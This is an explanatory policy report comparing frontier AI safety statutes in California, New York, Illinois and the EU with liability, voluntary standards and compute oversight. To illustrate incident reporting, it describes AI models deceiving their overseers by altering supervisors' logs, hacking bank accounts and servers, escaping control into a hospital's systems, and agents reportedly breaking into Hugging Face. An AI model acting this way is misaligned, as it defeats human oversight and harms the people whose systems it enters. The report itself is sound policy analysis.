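# Regulating frontier AI: safety statutes compared with liability, voluntary standards and compute oversight

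## What frontier AI rules try to prevent, and the tools available

Frontier AI regulation is government law and policy for the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, California and New York adopted statutes in 2025, and Illinois had approved another by mid-2026. The US federal government had no such statute at that point and had spent much of the previous year trying to stop the states from writing theirs.

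An AI model is a complicated mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that the commercially important models were until recently narrow. A model might drive a car or diagnose a disease, but no single model did both. A single foundation model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out a long plan on a computer. Developers first train it on enormous bodies of data, including much of the text on the internet, and then improve it with further training. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time, as defined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

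That definition is of no use to a legislature because the most capable models keep changing. The California report's examples, from March 2025, include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind. Legislators therefore need a measurable proxy for "most capable", and they usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A typical American threshold is 10^26 operations. People disagree about whether compute identifies the dangerous models.

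### Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

American bills usually set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine state, European and industry frameworks. All the state bills in the comparison cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system carries out with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI itself. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

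One fear is that a model could give a small group the kind of help with biological weapons that once required trained specialists. Cyberattacks are the least hypothetical of the risks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems by itself. CSIS reports that the Trump administration, which until then had firmly opposed new AI rules, briefly considered requiring a government review of models before release. In June it settled for a voluntary review.

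Loss of control means that a model acts in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended, and that they can't readily stop. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a small hypothetical example in which a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts. In a catastrophic case, the system would be far more capable, and people would notice too late or be unable to intervene.

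The debate over regulation is mostly about events that have not happened. Bommasani and colleagues say that the harms could be severe and in some cases irreversible, and that experts disagree about how likely they are. Ramakrishnan describes the risks of biological weapons and of AI escaping human control as still poorly understood, which seems fair.

### Why a developer may take too little care

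A company that releases a powerful model collects the revenue, but if a stranger uses the model to make a pathogen, most of the people who fall ill will have bought nothing from the company and had no say in the release. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil treats this externality as the core policy problem of frontier AI.

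Suppose, for example, that three more months of testing would cost a developer $100 million in delayed sales and cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The testing would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so for society as a whole it is worth the cost. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, the testing is worth only $50 million to the developer. A company that considers only its own finances would then skip the testing, even if it wasn't reckless and judged the risk correctly.

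Weil (2025) points out in *The case for AI liability* that customers harmed by a product can leave for a competitor or demand compensation, which gives developers a reason to protect their users. Third parties lack this leverage. Competition may weaken the incentive for safety further. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one company's careless practices give others less reason to be careful. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) also attributes underinvestment in safety to racing, firms' inability to pay for a catastrophe, and slow regulators. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), adds that safety research is partly a public good. A discovery about how to make models safe helps everyone, including rivals who paid nothing for it, so each company has reason to do less research than the companies would collectively want.

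Developers also fail to capture many of the benefits of their models, such as a medical discovery that a customer makes with one. A rule that charged a company for every outside harm and paid it nothing for outside benefits could in principle produce too little AI, and Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly for this reason. Weil would rather subsidize the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, than excuse companies from paying for the harms. Both accept that private and social incentives diverge, but the size of the divergence depends on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows.

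### Four tools

Safety statutes put duties on developers directly. Those that American states have passed are mostly disclosure laws, which require a developer to publish a safety framework describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them, follow that framework, and report serious incidents. These laws let the developer choose how safe to be, whereas under a binding safety standard the government, or a body acting under its authority, makes that choice. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Illinois's newer law requires a third-party audit of the developer's models or practices. A licensing law would be stricter still, requiring a company to obtain a license before it trains or releases a model.

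Tort law, the largely judge-made law under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury, applies to new technologies without a new statute. Under negligence, a developer is liable if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it is liable for harm it caused even if it was careful. Negligence is the ordinary rule in the United States, and courts are reluctant to extend strict liability beyond a short list of activities, such as storing explosives in a town. There is very little case law on how these rules apply to developers of general-purpose models.

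Much existing safety practice rests on voluntary standards. Sixteen AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have agreed to let CAISI, the US government body that tests frontier models, examine their models before release. Some proposals would reward participation with legal protection, an arrangement lawyers call a safe harbor. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would let developers opt into private certification and protect those that do from tort suits over what users do with their models.

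Compute oversight applies earlier in the supply chain. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips in large data centers, and a handful of companies make the chips or rent out the computing. A government can restrict who buys the chips, or require cloud companies to know what their customers are doing. S.B. 1047 would have put duties on computing providers as well as developers. But the same chips can train both dangerous and harmless models. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the industry through seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and warns that interventions get blunter the further upstream they go.

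### When a rule acts, and what it attaches to

Arguments about these tools often confuse two separate matters, one of which is timing. Some rules apply before harm occurs (*ex ante*) and require precautions, while others apply afterward (*ex post*) and make someone pay for the harm. A fine for breaking a safety rule is *ex ante*, since a regulator can impose it when nobody has been hurt. Compulsory liability insurance falls in between because the company must buy cover before it deploys a model, but the price reflects what it might later have to pay. Weil, who favors the idea, calls it a bit of a hybrid.

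Rules also differ in what triggers them, which can be a model, a use, a company or a chip. Any of these triggers can be combined with either timing.

| The rule attaches to | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A duty to test any model above a compute threshold before release | Strict liability for damage that a model causes when no user intended it |
| A use | A ban on using AI to break into computers | A suit against the person who used a model to steal bank logins |
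| A company | A duty on large developers to publish a safety framework | A negligence suit over a developer's poor security |
| A chip | A license to export advanced chips | A suit against a cloud company that ignored an obvious attack on its machines |

The labels "for regulation" and "against regulation" hide most of what people disagree about. Someone who opposes every duty on models before release may still want developers to be liable for harm their models cause, and someone who wants strict rules in advance may want them to apply only to how models are used. Statutes also mix the categories. A state law may use training compute to decide which models it covers, then impose some duties only on companies with enough revenue, so two firms with equally capable models can have different obligations.

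The EU AI Act regulates both certain high-risk applications and general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends this split, arguing that a frontier model's capabilities can be a threat whatever use its developer intended. Opponents of model-level rules reject that premise.

### Shavell's four considerations

Economists' standard way of choosing between making injurers pay for harm afterwards and regulating safety beforehand comes from Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). It compares the two on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

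The choice between safety rules and liability depends first on who knows more about the risk. A regulator that writes a safety rule has to know how dangerous the activity is and which precautions are worth taking. Under strict liability, a court mostly needs to know what harm occurred and who caused it, and the party that creates the risk decides which precautions to take. Liability therefore looks better the more private parties know relative to the government. Frontier developers have more information than regulators and have it earlier, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Some of it is tacit knowledge that even compulsory reporting would not convey. But the developers' own understanding of the worst risks is limited.

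However, developers' limited ability to pay weakens the deterrent effect of liability. A company worth $10 billion loses the same $10 billion whether it causes a disaster of that size or one a hundred times larger, so the threat of damages stops growing when society would want it to keep growing. Such a company is called judgment-proof, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses that large firms can be judgment-proof as well as poor individuals. The largest developers could pay for a disaster near the statutes' $1 billion floor, but not for a pandemic.

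Those who cause harm may also avoid being sued because victims can't tell who hurt them or can't prove it. Where that is common, liability deters too little, and the case for rules that apply before harm occurs is stronger. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that when a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank details, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The developer can also argue that the criminal's act was unforeseeable and breaks the chain of responsibility. Weil is more hopeful and expects it to be easier to trace AI harms to a particular system than, for example, to trace damage from a ton of carbon dioxide to its emitter. A catastrophe would be conspicuous, but proving which model contributed to it might still be hard.

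The last consideration is the cost of running each system. Courts and lawyers cost money only when there is harm to litigate, while a regulator has to inspect everyone every year, including those who are careful. This favors liability when harm is rare. For frontier AI, liability may save only a modest amount because there are few developers to inspect. But an agency would need staff who understand the technology, and AI companies are competing to hire the same people.

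Shavell thought that legal systems had got the division about right, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI is harder to classify because the developers' knowledge favors liability, as with ordinary accidents, while the scale of the possible harm favors regulation, as with environmental hazards.

### Which tool should lead

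Policymakers can use more than one of these tools. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that regulation alone does not produce the right level of care because the regulator lacks information, and that liability alone does not because some people who cause harm are not sued or cannot pay. Using the two together is generally better.

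In practice, the tools already reinforce one another. Courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. Voluntary standards can also affect liability. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that when a developer publicly acknowledges catastrophic risks and promises to follow a standard, it helps define the reasonable care that a court may later expect of it.

The remaining disagreement is mostly over which tool should lead. Weil wants liability at the center, with other tools to fill the gaps. Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a subsidiary role and would probably choose administrative regulation if they had to pick one tool. Ramakrishnan, a co-author of that piece, has since argued at length that negligence is the right basis for tort suits over frontier models, and ends by calling rules that apply before harm occurs urgently necessary.

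Disagreement is sharper when adopting one tool means giving up another. Ball's certification plan would give up some tort suits in exchange for safety practices that an outside body has checked. A legislature can also make companies that comply with its safety rules immune from suit, though van der Merwe and colleagues advise caution. Congress can also displace state law, which is called preemption. Weil objected to a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules in 2025 because it would have removed the emerging state rules on liability without replacing them.

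## The case for disclosure laws

The frontier safety statutes that California, New York and Illinois have enacted rely on disclosure and let developers decide the level of safety. Much of the reasoning for this design comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Governor Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed the stricter S.B. 1047, and the final version appeared in June 2025. In it, Bommasani and colleagues set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", without endorsing a particular bill. S.B. 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, put several of these principles into law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) updated the argument in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the law that was published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They are close to their subject, as Singer was a lead writer of both reports, and since the second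 was finished, one of its contributors has joined the state office that receives developers' reports and another has joined Anthropic.

### Trust but verify

Frontier developers understand their models better than any regulator does, which is a reason for regulators not to write detailed safety rules yet. But outsiders can't easily check what the developers know. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas", including security practices, testing before release and effects after release.

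Under a disclosure law, an AI developer designs its own safety practices because it has the expertise. It must publish those practices, and the state can penalize it for departing from them. Whistleblowers, outside evaluators and incident reports give officials some way to check whether the company's public statements are true.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues put more weight on learning. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that produces evidence eases this dilemma, since officials should write better rules after reading several years of safety frameworks and incident reports. They may not need new rules. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an existing agency may already have the authority to deal with a problem that an incident report reveals.

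The argument also appeals to people who are wary of regulation. The American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank that usually favors light regulation, published John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

California's legislators acknowledged in S.B. 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not every company's reporting was consistent or sufficient. For the best-known companies, then, compulsory publication adds more legal force than information. Most of what officials couldn't have read on a company's website comes from incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, so the argument that disclosure laws help the government learn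 depends heavily on those two parts of the law.

### California's law, from training to release

The California Legislature's *S.B. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. The example of an imaginary developer, Larkspur, shows how the law works.

Larkspur plans to train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then improve it with another 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Neither stage alone reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the law counts later training together with the original run. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so Larkspur is a frontier developer. It becomes one when it starts training, because the definition includes companies that intend to use that much computing.

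Larkspur and its affiliates had $2 billion in revenue last year, which is above the $500 million threshold for a "large frontier developer". Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers. A startup with the same model and $40 million in revenue would have to publish a short report on the model and report serious incidents, but the law's fines would not apply to it.

Larkspur must first publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles a model that gets around human oversight inside the company.

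These requirements concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and dangerous information that a model repeats from public sources.

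The law lets Larkspur choose what its framework promises. A developer only has to explain "whether and how" it assesses and manages these risks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which analyzed the bill shortly before it passed. Suppose Larkspur writes that it will test whether each new model can help someone make pathogens, and that it will not release a model that fails until filters block the dangerous answers. The law didn't require Larkspur to make this promise, but after publishing it, Larkspur would break the law by skipping the test.

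Larkspur must review the framework at least once a year. It may weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

When the model is ready, Larkspur publishes a transparency report with basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on them. Because Larkspur is a large developer, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in the system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model. It may black out trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

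No official has to approve the release. Larkspur can publish the report and the model on the same day.

Larkspur's own staff may use the model extensively before any customer does, and the law also covers this internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that Larkspur chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't see these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required Larkspur to publish its internal assessments, but legislators dropped that requirement in the late amendments that the committee lists.

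### What counts as an incident

A few weeks after the release, Larkspur's engineers discover that a copy of the model they use to write software has been altering the logs that its human supervisors read. Nobody was hurt, but the law still treats a model's deception of its own developer as a "critical safety incident" if three conditions hold: the model was subverting controls or monitoring, this happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and the way it happened shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If Larkspur concludes that all three hold, it has 15 days from the discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services. Larkspur has considerable discretion in judging the third condition.

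Suppose the model also gets into a hospital's computers, beyond anyone's control, and a patient is injured when equipment fails. Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury is always reportable. If other patients are in imminent danger, Larkspur must tell the police or another appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Suppose instead that the model breaks into another company's servers and steals data, causing $20 million in damage. Nobody is injured, the damage is far below $1 billion and the model hasn't deceived Larkspur, so Larkspur has no duty to report the break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that the state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold.

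This gap is partly the result of a late amendment, listed by the committee, that limited several kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Companies understandably don't want to report every oddity. But much of what a regulator would want to study is near misses, particularly when the disasters in question have not happened yet, and a law that mostly covers incidents that cause injury will collect few reports of them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who defend the law, also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

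An incident report doesn't automatically lead to further action. The Office of Emergency Services must review each report, may pass it to other parts of government, and from January 2027 must publish an anonymized annual summary. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, objects that the state laws require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation follows or what evidence they must keep.

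### Whistleblowers and fines

If Larkspur decides not to report the altered logs, the state may find out only from an employee. S.B. 53 forbids Larkspur to punish or gag "covered" employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If a covered employee sues after being dismissed and shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, Larkspur must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Larkspur must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update.

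S.B. 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone on Larkspur's safety team qualifies, but an engineer on another team who comes across the same logs probably does not, and late amendments removed contractors. Winshell (2025) criticizes this narrowing in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. "Illusion" seems too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of S.B. 53, though it helps them less if they report a danger that breaks no law.

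The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if Larkspur fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, departs from its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.05% of Larkspur's annual revenue, though fines for several violations could add up. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Members of the public can't sue under these provisions, but S.B. 53 leaves existing legal rights and remedies intact, so someone harmed by Larkspur's model could still sue for negligence.

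### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite parts of it. She complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

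New York's rewritten RAISE Act uses California's compute threshold and requires similar frameworks and reports, but it gives developers less time to report an incident, only 72 hours. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act and make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could matter more than the shorter deadline, because the case for disclosure laws depends on someone adding detail as they learn, and the office can do that through its rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update the law's main definitions. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to CSIS.

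Illinois went further than California and New York with S.B. 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It is the only American law that requires an outside body to audit developers' safety practices (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must be audited every year. California's legislators had considered audits starting in 2030, and New York's first bill included an outside check, but both states removed the requirement. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits do not start until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

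Anthropic supported the California and Illinois bills, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed California's. The state laws appeal to large developers partly because they are so alike. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since a company is unlikely to run its frontier models differently in each state.

Congress may copy the states' approach too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, closely follows the state laws. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, which would close part of California's gap. The draft would also suspend state laws on model development for three years.

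### The European Union's duties

The EU AI Act goes beyond disclosure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines it runs on.

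European law differs most from California's in requiring developers to reduce risk. Larkspur complies with S.B. 53 if it truthfully describes its approach to catastrophic risk and follows it. In Europe, it could do both and still break the law if its approach left too much risk in place. CSIS finds that the European regime also covers more models than any American state law, and more kinds of harm, including environmental damage and disruption of infrastructure.

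The Act is brief about what adequate testing or mitigation involves. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show it some other way. Under the chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to writing a safety framework, deciding in advance what level of risk they will accept, and giving the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The chapter also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A developer could therefore have to report a break-in like the one in the Larkspur example within five days in Europe,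 even though nobody was injured.

Under the timetable in the 2024 Act, these duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Larkspur's maximum would be $60 million.

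| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Training compute | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, or designation |
| Revenue line for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
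| Outside audit of safety practices | Optional | Optional | Yearly | Not required by the Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million; possibly $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The entry for New York's fines is uncertain because published summaries differ. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum at $3 million for later violations, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts it at $1 million per violation.

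### A standard that the developer writes

Critics of the American laws mainly object that each developer writes the standard the state will judge it by. A company can therefore comply fully by following a weak framework, or break the law by falling slightly short of a demanding one.

The rules may even encourage companies to be vague. Larkspur could promise that its filters will block 99% of dangerous biology questions in testing, or it could promise "safeguards that we consider appropriate". If the filters block only 95%, the attorney general has a clear case if Larkspur made the first promise and hardly any case if it made the second. Because the law adds the risk of a fine to the embarrassment of promising too much, Larkspur's lawyers will have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

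Compliance is also difficult to check. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), argues that California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this argument. As enacted, S.B. 53 gives no agency a right to inspect a developer's models, and developers decide how much to involve outside assessors.

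Defenders reply that somebody has to write the standard, and that officials who know less than the developers might write a worse one. They can also point out that a developer has to address all ten subjects, including how it incorporates national and international standards, so as those standards mature, a company that ignores them will have to do so in public. Customers, journalists and rival companies can compare frameworks, as can plaintiffs when they argue about what reasonable care requires.

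Illinois's audits address the second complaint better than the first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes them as compliance audits. An auditor can discover that Larkspur never ran a test it had promised, but can check little if the promise was vague. The federal draft would also have auditors judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate.

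The defenders' best reply is that disclosure is a first step. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that S.B. 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models. This is a persuasive defense of passing the law in 2025, but it weakens each year if the state collects little that it didn't already know, or if nobody uses what it collects to write better rules. Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough". In November 2026 his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

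## The case for binding standards, mandatory audits and shutdown powers

In August 2024, a year before S.B. 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, S.B. 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or help cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. According to the legislature's digest, the bill would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an outside audit every year from 2026.

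S.B. 1047 would not have required developers to get official approval. A developer would have decided for itself whether a risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have sued if it decided badly. But a developer that followed a careless protocol could still have broken the law, which is not true under S.B. 53.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to which models the bill covered. It applied only to the largest and most expensive ones, although a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and he thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model where mistakes are dangerous. *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI* reports that he called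 the bill too stringent and restrictive. His concern about small models is a reason to cover more of them, while his concern about basic functions is a reason to regulate uses instead.

### Why disclosure might not be enough

The argument for stronger rules begins with irreversible harms. Fines and damages make a company pay afterward, but payment doesn't help people who have died in an epidemic. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and others wrote to Senate leaders that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Irreversibility alone isn't enough to justify binding rules, though. Bommasani and colleagues also thought that some harms might be irreversible, but they recommended disclosure.

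Competition is another argument for binding rules. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, and its main rival would each accept a two-month delay for safety tests if the other did the same. Without a rule, each expects the other to release first and take its customers, so both cut the tests short. A legal minimum lets both complete the tests, as they would have preferred. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that over the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, with no external standard to prevent it.

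Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication can't solve the problem of companies assessing their own safety, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to see those details. Their argument is compatible with letting each developer choose its own level of safety, as long as an outsider checks that the developer is telling the truth.

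ARI goes further and wants the government to set the level. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* accepts that developers have the deepest expertise and says they should contribute to the standards but not write them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) bases its proposal on the rules for nuclear facilities and pathogen laboratories. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and examiners would work inside the companies. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is stricter still. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, the bill would forbid developers to deploy covered models unless they took part in a federal evaluation program, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill's text also calls for a plan that would recommend licensing requirements.

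The argument is weakest where it moves from outside checking to a government standard. A company's bias is a good reason to let officials decide only if they will decide better, and people disagree about whether they know enough to do so. The nuclear comparison is not much help, because engineers can measure how much radioactive material a building holds, but nobody has an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is.

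A separate argument for shutdown powers is that they let a regulator act quickly. Any agency takes months to write a standard, and a new danger may appear in the meantime. ARI therefore treats emergency orders as a backstop for unforeseen threats that existing standards do not cover.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

Governor Newsom has since moved well beyond S.B. 1047, the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he ordered a review of California's AI safety laws, and on November 18 he published the resulting recommendations. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident and maintain verified procedures for containing and shutting down a model. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown itself,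 whereas S.B. 1047 would have required officials to ask a court.

The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The governor's office fears that people could lose sight of how AI is developing, and then lose control of it. S.B. 1047 had nothing comparable. Such a cap would restrict how a company does its research, even if no customer ever used the resulting model. It would also be hard to define. If Larkspur's models propose the experiments, write the code and read the results while one engineer approves each step, there is still human input, but not much. ARI's framework would instead have developers file confidential quarterly reports on the automation of their research, and report major changes within four business days.

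None of these proposals is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California has already passed two laws that prepare for outside checks. S.B. 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety, and A.B. 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

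### The federal proposals

Congress has several versions of these ideas before it but has enacted none. The Great American AI Act's sponsors revised the frontier provisions of their June draft and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act in July. The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, and its sponsors are still taking comments on the text. ARI's framework is a proposal from an advocacy group.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | ARI's framework |
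|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Outline, November 19, 2026 | Advocacy proposal |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Frontier developers | Frontier developers that spend $100 million a year on training |
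| Who sets the standard | Developers, subject to an auditor's view of adequacy | Government sets minimum requirements for frameworks | Federal law | Government, with regular updates |
| Who checks | Licensed private auditors, every six months | Yearly auditors, plus continuous verifiers for the largest | Outside reviewers | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Commerce secretary, 45 or 90 days | Yes, for serious and immediate danger | Senior officials, 72 hours, then a court |

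The June draft would rely on private auditors to judge both whether a developer's framework did enough about catastrophic risk and whether the developer followed it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. CAISI would license the auditors but write only voluntary standards. The FRONTIER Act would add minimum requirements for frameworks, which a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write, according to that bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), also from Trahan's office. Larkspur, with $2 billion in revenue, would need a yearly compliance audit if it had spent $1 billion on AI in the past three years. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would need a verifier to assess continuously whether their precautions were adequate.

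The verifier's test of adequacy under the FRONTIER Act is looser than it sounds. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $10 billion, so on a simple reading it passes. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of such a disaster, whatever the benefits. Much would depend on how the verifiers, and eventually the courts, weighed the benefits against the risk.

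The proposals also differ considerably on emergency powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. ARI would instead require the government to go to court. Its emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless officials petitioned for an extension, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

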